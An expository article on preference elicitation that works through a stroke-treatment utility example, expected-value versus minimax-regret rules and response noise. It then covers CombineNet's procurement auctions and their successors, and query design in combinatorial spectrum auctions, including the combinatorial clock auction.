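# Preference Elicitation in Practice: Auctions, Recommenders and Clinical Decisions

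## Asking about preferences under uncertainty

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn their preferences well enough to make good decisions for them or advise them. Its tools come from decision theory, economics and market research. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built these tools into programs that choose each question based on the answers so far. Companies, governments, universities, websites and hospitals have tried such programs, or simpler related methods, for decisions about purchases, radio licences, course places, films and medical treatments.

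The central concept is the utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. When an option could lead to any of several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this rule in the 1940s by showing that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of these conditions is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so an analyst can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

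Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of a stroke. Treatment cuts the risk to 2% but requires daily tablets and has side effects. A stroke has utility 0, and life with neither a stroke nor treatment has utility 1. Life on treatment without a stroke has a utility u between these, which differs from patient to patient. Assume u is equally likely to take any value from 0.90 to 1.00. The expected utility is 0.98u with treatment and 0.95 without it. The two are equal when u = 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969.

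| Utility of life on treatment (u) | Expected utility of treating | Expected utility of not treating | Better choice | Loss from the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.950 | Not treating | 0.068 |
| 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.950 | Not treating | 0.019 |
| 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.950 | Tie | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.950 | Treating | 0.030 |

Only one number is missing here, and a short interview might supply it, but real problems have far more missing numbers. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a decision about prenatal testing whose outcomes vary on five attributes, giving 108 combinations, of which more than 70 can occur in practice. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a car-rental problem with 62 billion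 possible configurations. Nobody can value these one at a time. People tire, many need training before they can answer at all, and different questioning methods produce very different numbers for the same person.

If the utility of a hire car is a sum of smaller functions, each covering a few features, the number of unknowns falls from 62 billion to 150. Asking about all 150 would still take a long interview, and much of it would be wasted, because a car that nobody can rent, or that is plainly worse than another, needs no exact value. The aim is therefore to reach a good decision while most of the utility function is still unknown.

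### A probability distribution or a set of possibilities

Chajewska and colleagues describe a partly known utility function by a probability distribution, which a program can learn from the recorded utilities of earlier patients. The best option is then the one with the highest expected utility averaged over the distribution, and the program needs only the mean of each unknown utility to find it. In the example, the mean of u is 0.95. Treating has an expected utility of 0.931 and not treating has 0.950, so a doctor who cannot ask any questions should not treat.

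The value of information is the expected improvement in the decision from learning an answer before deciding. For a yes-or-no question it is

P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now).

Suppose the doctor asks whether u exceeds 0.969. The chance of a yes is 0.306. Patients who say yes have an average u of 0.985, and treating them yields 0.965. If the patient says no, not treating remains best, at 0.950. The question is therefore worth 0.306 × 0.965 + 0.694 × 0.950 − 0.950, or about 0.0046. One unit on this scale is the difference between good health and the bad event, so asking a thousand such patients would do as much good as sparing four or five of them the event.

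No other cut-off is worth as much. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable cut-off always lies where two strategies tie. The expected utility of each strategy is a straight line in u, and an answer can improve the decision only if it changes which line is highest. Asking whether u exceeds 0.95 would split the patients in half but is worth only 0.0028.

Many recent designs choose questions by a different criterion, information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the preferences themselves. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes it among the rules for choosing what to ask a new user of an AI system. The question at 0.95 ranks higher under this criterion, with 1 bit of information against 0.89, although it improves the decision only 60% as much. Information gain makes most sense when the answers will be used for many later decisions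 that nobody can list yet.

The program stops asking questions once the expected loss falls below a threshold the designer has set. For a given utility function, the loss is the expected utility of the best option minus that of the option the program would recommend. The expected loss is the average of this difference over the current distribution of utility functions. In the example, it starts at 0.0046, which equals the value of the best question because a truthful answer at 0.969 would remove all of the expected loss. A doctor who set the threshold at 0.005 would therefore not ask any questions.

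The other approach drops the probabilities and keeps only the set U of utility functions that fit the answers so far. Boutilier and colleagues define the maximum regret of an option x as

MR(x) = the maximum, over every u in U and every available option x′, of u(x′) − u(x).

The maximum regret of an option x is the utility lost by choosing x instead of the best alternative x′, under the utility function u that makes this loss largest. Minimax regret recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and the program keeps asking questions until that regret falls below a tolerance. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, extend the definition to gambles by replacing u(x) and u(x′) with expected utilities.

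Not treating the patient loses at most 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 relative to treating, if u is 1.00. Treating loses at most 0.95 − 0.882 = 0.068 relative to not treating, if u is 0.90. The minimax regret choice is therefore also not to treat. If the patient truthfully says whether u is above or below 0.969, the maximum regret falls to zero with either answer.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose most patients hardly mind the tablets, so that the mean of u is 0.98, though a few still have values as low as 0.90. Averaging now favours treating, at 0.960 against 0.950. Minimax regret still favours not treating, because the range has not changed and the rule ignores how rare the low values are. Critics have long complained that this makes the rule too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues reply that trustworthy distributions over utility functions are hard to obtain and awkward to compute with, whereas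 bounds are easy to obtain. They add that a good average is "cold comfort" to somebody whose own result is poor, and mention buyers in procurement who wanted a guarantee. A hospital with good records of past patients' utilities would waste that data by using minimax regret, but the complaint is much weaker when no such records exist.

Under either approach, a question should be relevant to the decision. Boutilier and colleagues compared several rules for choosing questions. One always halved the widest remaining gap in the utility function, and it did badly because many of its questions were about cars that did not exist. A better rule limited questions to features of the current recommendation or of the alternative that the adversary would pick. In the car-rental problem, it cut average regret from about 18% of the optimal utility to under 2% in 80 questions. These trials used simulated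 users who always answered correctly.

### Kinds of question

Hardly anyone can say that life on tablets has a utility of 0.96. In the standard gamble, an interviewer instead infers the number from how great a risk of a worse outcome the person would accept to gain a better one. The patient in the example would choose between life on treatment for certain and a gamble with a 96.9% chance of life without tablets and a 3.1% chance of the stroke. The gamble's expected utility is 0.969, so if the patient prefers the certain option, u, the utility of life on treatment, is above 0.969. To find u, the interviewer changes the probability until the patient is indifferent between the two options.

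Stein, Dyer and colleagues (2006), in *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel*, put this procedure on a website for members of the British public. Panel members read a short description of a health state and imagined living in it for at least twenty years, or for the rest of their lives if they expected to live less than that. They then compared living in that state for certain with a gamble between full health and death, shown as a bag of coloured balls. The chance of full health rose in steps of five percentage points up to 95%, then in steps of one point. At each step they chose the health state, the gamble or "uncertain". Anyone who would gamble even when death was certain had to confirm that they thought the state was worse than being dead, and then moved to a separate set of choices. The one-point steps are only just fine enough for the treatment example, where the decision depends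 on whether u is above or below 0.969.

The order in which interviewers present the probabilities also affects the final number, according to research that Chajewska and colleagues cite. Some interviewers raise or lower the probability in small steps, while others alternate between high and low values or halve the interval each time.

A bound question asks whether a utility lies above a given value, and the answer either raises the lower limit on that utility or lowers the upper one. Benabbou and Perny set the value at the middle of the widest remaining interval, so each answer halves that interval.

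Comparison questions ask which of two outcomes the person prefers. They are often the most natural questions to ask about flats or films, but an answer shows only which outcome the person prefers and not, directly, by how much. They also become hard when each alternative is a plan with many possible results, so Benabbou and Perny ask people to compare a certain outcome with a simple gamble instead of comparing whole plans. In the treatment example, the simplest comparison is "do you want the treatment?", and for a patient who maximises expected utility, the answer gives the same information as the standard gamble at 0.969. The reason to use the gamble must then be that patients find it easier to answer well, since it leaves the arithmetic of 5% and 2% to the doctor. This would need to be tested with patients.

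Buyers and bidders are also asked to value bundles, such as how much they would pay for two licences together. Adding up the separate values gives too little if each item makes the other more useful, and too much if one can replace the other. Twenty items form more than a million bundles. Answers given in money are all on one scale, but Boutilier and colleagues note that with other kinds of utility, a program may need to ask extra questions to make the parts of the function comparable.

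### Wrong answers

All the figures so far assume truthful answers. Response noise is variation in a person's answers that does not reflect a difference in preference. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) list limited attention, mood changes and misreading the question among its sources.

Let the patient answer wrongly with probability e, whatever the true u, and let the doctor treat after every yes. Of all patients, 30.6% should have treatment and gain 0.015 from it on average. The other 69.4% would lose 0.034 on average. The question is then worth

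0.0046 × (1 − e) − 0.0236 × e.

The value of asking the question reaches zero when e is about 16%. Beyond that point, the doctor does better to ignore the answer and not treat. The limit is low because a false yes does much more harm in total than a true yes does good, and moving the cut-off does not raise the limit.

People can come close to that limit. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people make the same 47 choices between money gambles four times. An average of 80.7% of repeated choices matched. Two answers with independent errors match with probability (1 − e)² + e², so that rate implies an error of about 11% per answer, which would leave the treatment question with a third of its value. Chen and Liu give an average match of 75–85% for risky choices, citing a 2001 experiment by the economist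 John Hey, though Spicer and colleagues put that experiment's average at 89.8% between adjacent rounds. People are less consistent when the options are nearly equal to them. In Aydogan and Gao (2020), *Experience and rationality under risk*, only 70.8% of repeated choices near indifference matched, which implies an error of about 18% and exceeds the limit.

A fixed error rate is too gloomy for the treatment question, however. Spicer and colleagues found that people were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in expected value, and mistakes between nearly equal options cost little. The usual noise model has this property. In its logit form, which researchers also use to learn from the comparisons that train language models, the chance of a yes is

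P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − q)/σ)),

where q is the cut-off and σ sets the amount of noise. With q at 0.969 and σ at 0.01, patients answer wrongly 13.4% of the time on average, mostly when their u is close to the cut-off. The question is still worth 0.0032. A flat error rate of 13.4% would leave 0.0008.

Asking again is another remedy. At an 18% error rate one answer is worthless, but a doctor who asks twice and treats only if both answers are yes gains 0.0023, if the errors are independent. A program that looks only one question ahead would not find this gain, and Chajewska and colleagues accept that limitation because planning whole sequences is intractable. However, the errors may well not be independent. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people grew more consistent with repetition without choosing gambles of higher expected value. They relied increasingly on simple rules of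 thumb, and someone who applies the same poor rule twice will repeat the error.

Wrong answers harm minimax regret differently. A false yes at 0.969 removes the patient's true utility function from the set, and the program then reports a maximum regret of zero while the patient may be losing as much as 0.068. Later answers may not expose the mistake. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their program never asks a question that allows an inconsistent reply, and the website of Stein and colleagues made people redo illogical sequences. Consistent answers from such systems are therefore little evidence that the people were reliable. Contradictions do appear when an interface allows them. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, a Korean survey of 407 people, 125 gave inconsistent answers to standard gambles and 84 did so on a simple rating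 scale.

Designers still differ over how much uncertainty to build into their methods. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes one true utility function and no errors. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) lists several noise models for comparisons, and the choice of model affects which pairs of items a program selects for comparison. With a constant noise parameter, it tends to select pairs that are far apart.

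### What asking costs, and what counts as evidence

Elicitation cost is the time, effort, money and goodwill used up in asking and answering questions. In principle, it should be measured on the same scale as the value of information, so that a program asks a question only when its value exceeds its cost. Chajewska and colleagues suggest assigning a higher cost to questions near the person's point of indifference, which are harder to answer, and a lower cost to a second question in a row about the same outcome. Few studies have measured these costs in units of utility.

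To recruit the British panel, Stein and colleagues wrote to 5,320 people, of whom 286 were willing to take part and 112 came to the three-hour training session. On average 41% of the panel then answered each set of questions, and 25 members formally withdrew within a year. These were volunteers valuing other people's illnesses for research, and patients facing their own decisions may well be more willing to answer. Still, non-response lowers the value of a question, just as error does. If 41% of patients answered the treatment question, its expected value would fall from 0.0046 to 0.0019. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) makes a similar adjustment, weighting the information in each survey question by the probability that people respond to it.

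Three measures therefore apply to any trial of these methods: whether people could answer the questions, whether their answers were consistent, and whether better decisions justified the burden of asking. Simulations measure none of these directly. They show how many questions a program needs when the answers come from a known utility function, as in the trials of Boutilier and colleagues and of Chen and Liu, or from stored interviews, as in those of Chajewska and colleagues. Studies with real users can measure understanding and consistency, but the users are usually volunteers, with researchers on hand to explain. In routine use, the people asked have a purchase to make or an illness to treat, and they can ignore the questions. Routine use gives the best evidence on the burden of asking, but there is seldom a comparison group to show what people would have chosen without the questions.

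## Purchasing auctions run by CombineNet

A large manufacturer buys cardboard, chemicals and lorry journeys from many suppliers, often under long-term contracts. In a simple reverse auction, suppliers compete for one item at a time and the lowest price wins. CombineNet, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2000 by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, instead ran combinatorial auctions, in which suppliers can bid on combinations of items. Its customers invited bids on many items together, suppliers attached conditions to their offers, and software worked out the award, the complete assignment of business to suppliers. Inbound Logistics' *CombineNet*, an article about transport buying at the chemical company DuPont, describes firms that had stopped dividing their routes into arbitrary bundles and asked carriers to bid on the routes that suited them.

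In *Expressiveness in Mechanisms and its Relation to Efficiency*, Sandholm gives the example of Procter & Gamble buying displays for shops. Some suppliers offered cardboard, colourants, printing, transport or installation separately, some offered finished displays, and others offered something in between. The software selected the cheapest combination after adjusting for the company's constraints and preferences, which also determined the displays it should buy ready-made.

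That adjustment matters because the cheapest award may involve dozens of suppliers, some of whom deliver late or might go out of business. The sellers' bids do not show how much extra the buyer would pay to avoid such an award. CombineNet therefore had to elicit preferences from the buyer, or "bid taker", as well as bids from the sellers.

### A price for each feature

In 2004 Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, defined the buyer's utility for an award x in units of money:

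u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x) − c(x).

Here c(x) is the cost of the award, each f is a feature such as the average delivery rating of the winning suppliers, and each weight w is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of that feature. No weight is negative, so if a buyer wants fewer suppliers, the feature is minus the number of suppliers. The authors concede that independent, linear terms are a strong assumption but say it often roughly holds. The assumption would fail for a firm that wants to cut its suppliers from twelve to six but strongly wants to avoid depending on just one, and they sketch an extension for such nonlinear preferences.

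If the buyer stated an exact value for every weight, the software could find the award with the highest utility, but Boutilier and colleagues assume the buyer gives only an upper and a lower bound for each one. Suppose a firm buying transport has only four awards worth considering and values having one fewer supplier at between $20,000 and $150,000.

| Suppliers in the award | Cost | Maximum regret | Better alternative in the worst case |
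|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $10.00m | $450,000 | 7 suppliers, if w is $150,000 |
| 9 | $10.05m | $50,000 | 7 suppliers, if w is $150,000 |
| 7 | $10.30m | $210,000 | 9 suppliers, if w is $20,000 |
| 4 | $10.90m | $750,000 | 9 suppliers, if w is $20,000 |

Minimax regret, the rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, selects nine suppliers. The buyer can lose at most $50,000 by following it, about half of one per cent of the spending, even though the upper bound on the weight is more than seven times the lower bound. Because utility is linear in the weight, the worst case always lies at one of the bounds, so the program does not need to search the values between them.

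### What buyers did instead

Boutilier and colleagues report that buyers at CombineNet were often willing to give loose bounds like these but would not tighten them without help, and that most tended to ignore weights altogether. The buyers preferred to impose a limit, such as at most five suppliers, then rerun the software and see how the award and its cost changed. After several reruns, they compared the awards and picked the one they liked best. Boutilier and colleagues call this process scenario navigation.

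These observations come from the company's experience with large purchases, without any count of buyers or auctions, and CombineNet supported the research. However, a later survey, *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022), supports them. It found that buyers applied such limits or adjustments in essentially all the auctions run with CombineNet's software, often together with scenario navigation. Buyers could even change the rules after the bids had arrived. According to the survey, auction theory does not yet explain how suppliers should bid when buyers may do this.

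Boutilier and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing weights. One is that people find precise trade-offs hard to construct, which decision analysts had documented at length. The other is that a firm may have no single set of weights. The finance director wants low costs, the marketing staff want punctual deliveries and the plant managers want few suppliers. The person running the auction may be unwilling to settle that disagreement by choosing the weights.

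The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An easier question, such as a choice between two awards, may help someone who finds weights difficult, but departments that disagree about weights may well disagree about the awards too. The paper reports no data that would separate the explanations. Loose bounds fit both, since a range can reflect one person's vague preferences or differences of opinion within a firm. The popularity of limits seems to fit disagreement slightly better, because a plant manager can ask for a limit of five suppliers and the finance director can see what it would cost.

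Calculating regret can also help when departments disagree. In the transport example, a finance director who would pay $30,000 to have one fewer supplier and a plant manager who would pay $110,000 both do best with nine suppliers, so they have nothing to negotiate. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that departments could stop arguing once the maximum regret is small.

They object that scenario navigation explores the possible awards neither sufficiently nor efficiently. In the example, a buyer who tried no limit, then at most eight suppliers, then at most five would see the awards with twelve, seven and four suppliers but miss the one with nine. If w were $60,000, twelve suppliers and seven would look equally good, and either choice would be $130,000 worse than nine. The buyer would see no warning of this on the screen. Trying every combination is hardly practical either, because five possible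 limits on each of six features make 15,625 scenarios. Computing them all would take about three and a half days at 19 seconds each, the average time per problem in their tests.

A hard limit can also misstate what the buyer wants. Most buyers who ask for at most five suppliers would accept a sixth who saved them millions. But each rerun in scenario navigation shows buyers how much a limit costs them given the bids received, which they would not learn from questions about weights. Sandholm presents this "what-if" analysis as the way buyers came to understand how cost traded off against quality, risk and ease of implementation.

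### Asking with sliders or comparisons

Boutilier and colleagues proposed instead to keep the loose bounds and tighten them only where this affects the decision. The program first finds the award that minimizes maximum regret. It then finds the rival award, and the weights within the bounds, that would make the buyer regret that choice most. The buyer sees both awards and responds, the program recalculates, and this repeats until the maximum regret is acceptably small.

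In one version, the buyer responds by moving sliders for the upper and lower bounds on each weight. In the transport example, the program recommends an award with nine suppliers. The rival award has seven and is better if w is at its upper bound of $150,000. A buyer who prefers nine suppliers lowers that bound, and the displayed regret falls until it reaches zero at $125,000. A buyer who prefers seven has to raise the lower bound instead, and the displayed regret does not change until the program computes a new recommendation.

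In the other version, the program asks which of the two awards the buyer prefers. Choosing between nine suppliers for $10.05 million and seven for $10.30 million shows whether w is above $125,000, and either answer settles the decision in this example. In general, if the buyer prefers the recommended award, the program rules out the weights that made the rival look best, and if the buyer prefers the rival, the program has to make a new recommendation. Buyers can also reply "I'm not sure", which the program takes to mean that the two awards are almost equally good. That seems risky, since the buyer might instead find the awards hard to compare or have colleagues who disagree. As in the treatment example, a wrong answer can also exclude the true weights.

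A real auction has too many possible awards to list as in the table, so the program starts with a single rival, finds the best award against it, and searches for the rival that would cause the most regret about that award. It adds this rival to a list, finds the award that does best against the whole list, and repeats. Once no new rival causes more regret than those on the list, the current award is the minimax choice. With 50 items and 500 bids, three or four rounds were usually enough, and the number of rounds hardly changed as the auctions grew from 10 items to 50.

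These tests used simulated buyers. The authors generated random auctions structured like the transport purchases they often encountered, with ten suppliers and five regions. The six features were the number of winning suppliers in each region and overall. All bids were for single items. The buyers' true weights usually lay near the middle of their bounds, and each slider movement covered half the distance between a bound and the true weight.

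Over 100 auctions, the first few slider movements cut the maximum regret steeply. On many auctions it soon reached zero, though on one it was still above zero after 100 movements. The actual loss was considerably smaller than the maximum regret throughout. Comparisons worked nearly as well in a preliminary test on auctions with 30 items and 300 bids, and the program took less than 11 seconds on average to process each answer. Sliders needed slightly fewer steps, but each movement gives the program more information than a yes or no does, and the paper doesn't name a winner because it has no measure of how much each step burdens the user. The tests show that the computation is fast enough and that a few correct answers greatly reduce the maximum regret, but not that purchasing staff could or would give those answers.

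### How suppliers bid

Suppliers could also submit package bids, the most direct way to state values for combinations, but Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that they rarely did. A package bid is a single bid for a set of items that wins all of them or none. Sandholm considers package bidding "much too impoverished" a language for practical use. For example, a carrier that could serve any of twenty routes but has enough lorries for only five would need 21,699 package bids to cover every feasible combination. If its costs add up across routes, it could express the same offer with twenty ordinary prices and one capacity limit.

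CombineNet promoted a richer set of options called expressive bidding. Suppliers could offer discounts that depended on winning other business, quote lower prices for larger volumes, limit their total supply or propose a different material. They could also break a price down into its component costs. For example, a carrier might offer up to ten vehicles on one route and twenty on another, as long as the total stayed below a limit and the two numbers stayed roughly in proportion.

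Other companies' auctions followed a similar pattern. *Online Appendix B* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2024), a catalogue of combinatorial auctions, describes purchases that the food company Mars made with IBM software. Packages typically made up less than 5% of bids where allowed, while more than 80% of bids used other expressive forms where those were available. When Denmark bought snow removal for its national roads in 2013, only five of 103 suppliers used package bids.

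Part of the reason is that good packages take effort to construct. In a study of road haulage summarised in the survey, the transport researcher Chris Caplice and colleagues found that carriers had difficulty building packages and took a long time to do it, and that package bids were rarely the cheapest way for shippers to cover a set of routes. Even after awarding a package, many shippers lacked the systems to send the carrier those loads together.

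Package bids were more popular in some auctions for bus services. They won between 30% and 85% of the contracts in a group of Swedish auctions in 2003 and 2004. In London, where an auction covered at most 21 routes, usually in one area, most bidders in the larger auctions submitted at least one package bid. Sandholm's conclusion therefore seems to apply better to purchases of hundreds of items than to small groups of neighbouring routes, where an operator can easily see which routes belong together. Eliciting bidders' values through successive questions is a separate technique that matters more in sales of radio spectrum.

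### Savings

By CombineNet's own figures, its auctions handled large sums. Sandholm, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble*, report that Procter & Gamble bought more than $3 billion of goods and services through them in the two and a half years to March 2005, with "recommended savings" of $294.8 million, or 9.6%. By 2006 the total for all customers was $35 billion, according to figures that Palacios-Huerta and colleagues collected. More than sixty companies had bought through the auctions and over 12,000 firms had bid, in purchases of between $2 million and $1.6 billion, and the reported year-on-year saving was 11.1%. Sandholm later put the totals at over 500 auctions, $40 billion in purchases and $5 billion in savings.

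None of these figures has a comparison group. A year-on-year saving may include the effect of a general fall in prices or of attracting more bidders, and "recommended" suggests that Procter & Gamble's figure is what the proposed awards would save. The figures are also weak evidence of how well CombineNet learned the buyers' preferences, because they measure cost. A firm that pays extra for a reliable supplier reports a smaller saving even when the decision is a good one.

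### From scenario navigation to automated questions

CombineNet intended to use automated elicitation, and Boutilier and colleagues announced plans to apply it to purchasing. The company's patent, *Method and Apparatus for Selecting a Desirable Allocation of Bids* (Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields, 2008), grew out of a February 2004 provisional application entitled "Automated Scenario Navigation". The provisional title suggests that the inventors saw the method as a replacement for the buyers' own exploration of scenarios.

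There is little sign that CombineNet's customers ever used the elicitation method, though a private trial is possible. The summary of the Procter & Gamble paper describes the company stating its own constraints and preferences. The paper cites the 2004 elicitation article, but that doesn't show that Procter & Gamble used the method. Sandholm's own account, which refers readers to his longer 2007 article for details, describes buyers learning about trade-offs by changing their constraints and preferences themselves. The catalogue by Palacios-Huerta and colleagues, which draws on another account he published in 2013, also lists scenario navigation by the buyer. CombineNet received six patents in 2010, including one on preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions. However, SupplyChainBrain reported that the benefits the company described to users were faster scenario analysis, more flexible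 collection of non-price data and support for complex purchases.

The software company SciQuest bought CombineNet, which had about 100 customers, for about $43 million in September 2013. SciQuest's announcement (2013) described CombineNet's software as a way to run scenarios that balanced cost, risk and timing with a firm's rules and preferences. SciQuest later renamed itself JAGGAER.

In November 2020, JAGGAER launched the Intelligent Award Navigator, an extension to its purchasing software that automates elicitation. According to JAGGAER's *The Intelligent Award Navigator* (2020), the program shows the user two awards that both satisfy the user's rules, asks which is better, and uses the answer to find the next pair. The company says customers had asked for help exploring options they had not considered. Boutilier and colleagues had made a similar criticism of scenario navigation sixteen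 years earlier. The program searches in the background and can send the next question to the user's phone, so the user doesn't have to wait for it.

The Navigator closely resembles the comparison version of the 2004 method, but JAGGAER credits "artificial intelligence" and "game theory" without naming an algorithm. It also doesn't mention a maximum regret or any other limit on what the user might lose by stopping. Without such a limit, the user gets better suggestions but still cannot tell whether a much better award remains unseen. JAGGAER says that experienced users have embraced the feature and that it has made new users less apprehensive, but gives no usage figures. A 2022 datasheet, JAGGAER's *Advanced Sourcing Optimizer & Contracts+*, adds that buyers get more options to present to their stakeholders, so negotiation within the buyer's firm evidently continues after the elicitation ends.

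Scenario navigation is still offered alongside the new feature. A 2025 product brief from JAGGAER lists "what-if" analysis, expressive bidding and the Navigator together, and a guide from its competitor Keelvar shows buyers how to compare awards under different assumptions about cost, risk, capacity and delivery times. In 2026 JAGGAER's *Sourcing Optimization* offers unlimited scenarios with constraints and "soft preferences". According to JAGGAER, the Navigator narrows these scenarios down and explains its choices. The product also includes weighted scoring, which requires the explicit weights that CombineNet's buyers avoided. JAGGAER promotes weighted scoring as a way to keep awards "defensible", which has more to do with justifying a decision to auditors and managers than with finding out what the buyer wants.

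## Government auctions of radio spectrum

Mobile-phone companies need licences to transmit on particular frequencies, and governments usually sell these licences by auction. To decide which company should get which licences, the government has to learn enough about how much several rival bidders value them, whereas CombineNet had to elicit the preferences of one buyer. The bidders also know that their answers affect what everyone pays.

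A bidder's values for individual licences don't fully describe its preferences, because some licences, such as those for neighbouring regions, may be worth more together. With n licences there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible packages, not counting the empty one, since each licence can be included or left out. Three licences form seven packages, and thirty form more than a billion (Nisan and Segal, 2005, *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*). No company could work out values for a billion packages, even though a computer today could transmit that many numbers.

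Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm note in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* that valuing even a single bundle can take a lot of computation or thought. For a mobile operator, a bundle of licences is worth the extra profit it would bring over the life of the licences, so valuing it means planning a network and forecasting its customers and costs. Frequencies around 700 MHz, for example, carry far and penetrate buildings well, so they need less infrastructure, as the Government of Canada (2014) explained when it sold them, but how much a company saves depends on the masts and licences it already has.

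From 1994 most governments used the simultaneous multi-round auction, in which companies bid on single licences, all on sale at once, over many rounds. Bidding on single licences creates what Palacios-Huerta and colleagues call exposure risk: a company that bids high for a set of licences may win only some of them and pay more than those are worth on their own. Package bids remove that risk, but n licences can form 2ⁿ − 1 packages, so somebody has to decide which ones to ask bidders about.

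### Asking only what the allocation needs

In 2001 Wolfram Conen and Tuomas Sandholm proposed that the auctioneer ask bidders for values a few at a time and stop once the answers prove which allocation is best. Hudson and Sandholm's *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* gives a small example with two bidders and two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8. Bidder 2 values A at 1, B at 6 and the pair at 9.

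Suppose a program asks both bidders what they would pay for items A and B together, then asks bidder 1 about A alone and bidder 2 about B alone. Bidder 1 values the pair at 8 and A at 4, and bidder 2 values B at 6. Giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields 4 + 6 = 10, which is more than either bidder would pay for the pair. Only the opposite split could yield more, so the program asks bidder 2 about A. If the answer is 1, the opposite split yields at most 1 + 8 = 9, because B alone cannot be worth more to bidder 1 than the pair. The program can then stop without asking bidder 1 about B.

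That saves one question in six, and the saving grows with the number of items. Hudson and Sandholm tested several policies on randomly generated values. With two bidders and ten items there are 2,046 values to ask for. A policy that chose at random among the packages a bidder might still win needed an average of 361, or less than 18%. A more elaborate rule from the 2001 proposal, which asked about the package that appeared in the most remaining allocations, needed about half the values or all of them, depending on how the program broke ties. Also asking bidders to compare packages lowered the random policy's average from 361 to 324, counting each comparison as a tenth of a question about a value.

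The simulated bidders knew all their values and answered truthfully. Hudson and Sandholm argue that suitable payments would give real bidders a reason to be truthful too, and Conen and Sandholm (2002) showed in *Partial-Revelation VCG Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* that one of their algorithms could find such payments without asking more questions. The number of questions is a harder problem. The number of possible questions doubles with every licence, so the number asked can grow even if it is a shrinking share of the total, and 361 business plans would already be too many for two companies.

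Nisan and Segal proved that, in general, no choice of questions avoids this growth. Any procedure that finds the best allocation must also find prices that support it. In the worst case with two bidders, that means a price for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 packages, which is as much information as one bidder's complete list of values. The result holds even if all bidders tell the truth. In the general case, even guaranteeing an approximate result better than selling everything as a single lot takes exponentially growing communication.

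The seller can ask fewer questions if it knows something about the shape of the bidders' values. Nisan and Segal show that one price per licence is enough if the licences are substitutes in a strict technical sense. Zinkevich and colleagues studied values given by a formula that combines the values of single items, using each item once. If the formula contains only sums and maximums, the seller can work it out completely by asking about every item and every pair, which would take 4,851 questions for 98 licences. They also found a method whose number of questions grows at the same rate for formulas that also include sets worth nothing unless complete, such as a flight and a hotel room for the same holiday. But a telecoms company's values may not fit any such formula, and thousands of valuations would still be far too many.

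### The combinatorial clock auction

Governments adopted a compromise called the combinatorial clock auction. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, chose it in 2008. Between 2012 and 2014, ten countries used it to raise about $20 billion, according to *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019).

The auction opens with a series of price rounds. The auctioneer announces a price for each licence, and each company names the one package it wants at those prices. If companies together want more of a licence than is for sale, its price goes up and the auctioneer asks again. These rounds end when no licence has excess demand. An honest request for package S at prices p reveals that

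v(S) − p(S) ≥ v(T) − p(T) for every other package T,

where v is the company's value. One answer therefore compares S with all the other packages at once. The company may still have to consider many packages to find the best one, but it doesn't have to report a value for any of them.

However, price rounds can miss important information about bidders' preferences. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2015) describes a sale of two items to three bidders. The first would pay 10 for A. The second would pay 4 for B or 10 for the pair, and the third would pay 10 for the pair only. The best allocation gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 14. But as the two prices rise together from zero, the second bidder always prefers the pair to B alone, and drops out at a price of 5 each without ever bidding for B alone. The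 price rounds end with B unsold and a total value of 10, or 71% of what was possible.

The auctioneer therefore then holds a sealed supplementary round. Companies can raise their earlier bids and bid on any other package, such as B alone. A computer then finds the combination of bids with the highest total, accepting at most one from each company. Winners usually pay less than they bid, because the price depends on what rivals offered for the same licences. A last stage settles the exact frequencies within each group of similar licences.

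Without further rules, a company could stay quiet during the price rounds, watch its rivals and bid only at the end. Activity rules discourage this. Each company has eligibility points that limit how much it can ask for, and it loses points when it asks for less. The auctioneer also uses the answers from the price rounds to limit the supplementary bids. If a company asked for S in the final price round, its bid b for another package T must satisfy

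b(T) ≤ b(S) + p(T) − p(S).

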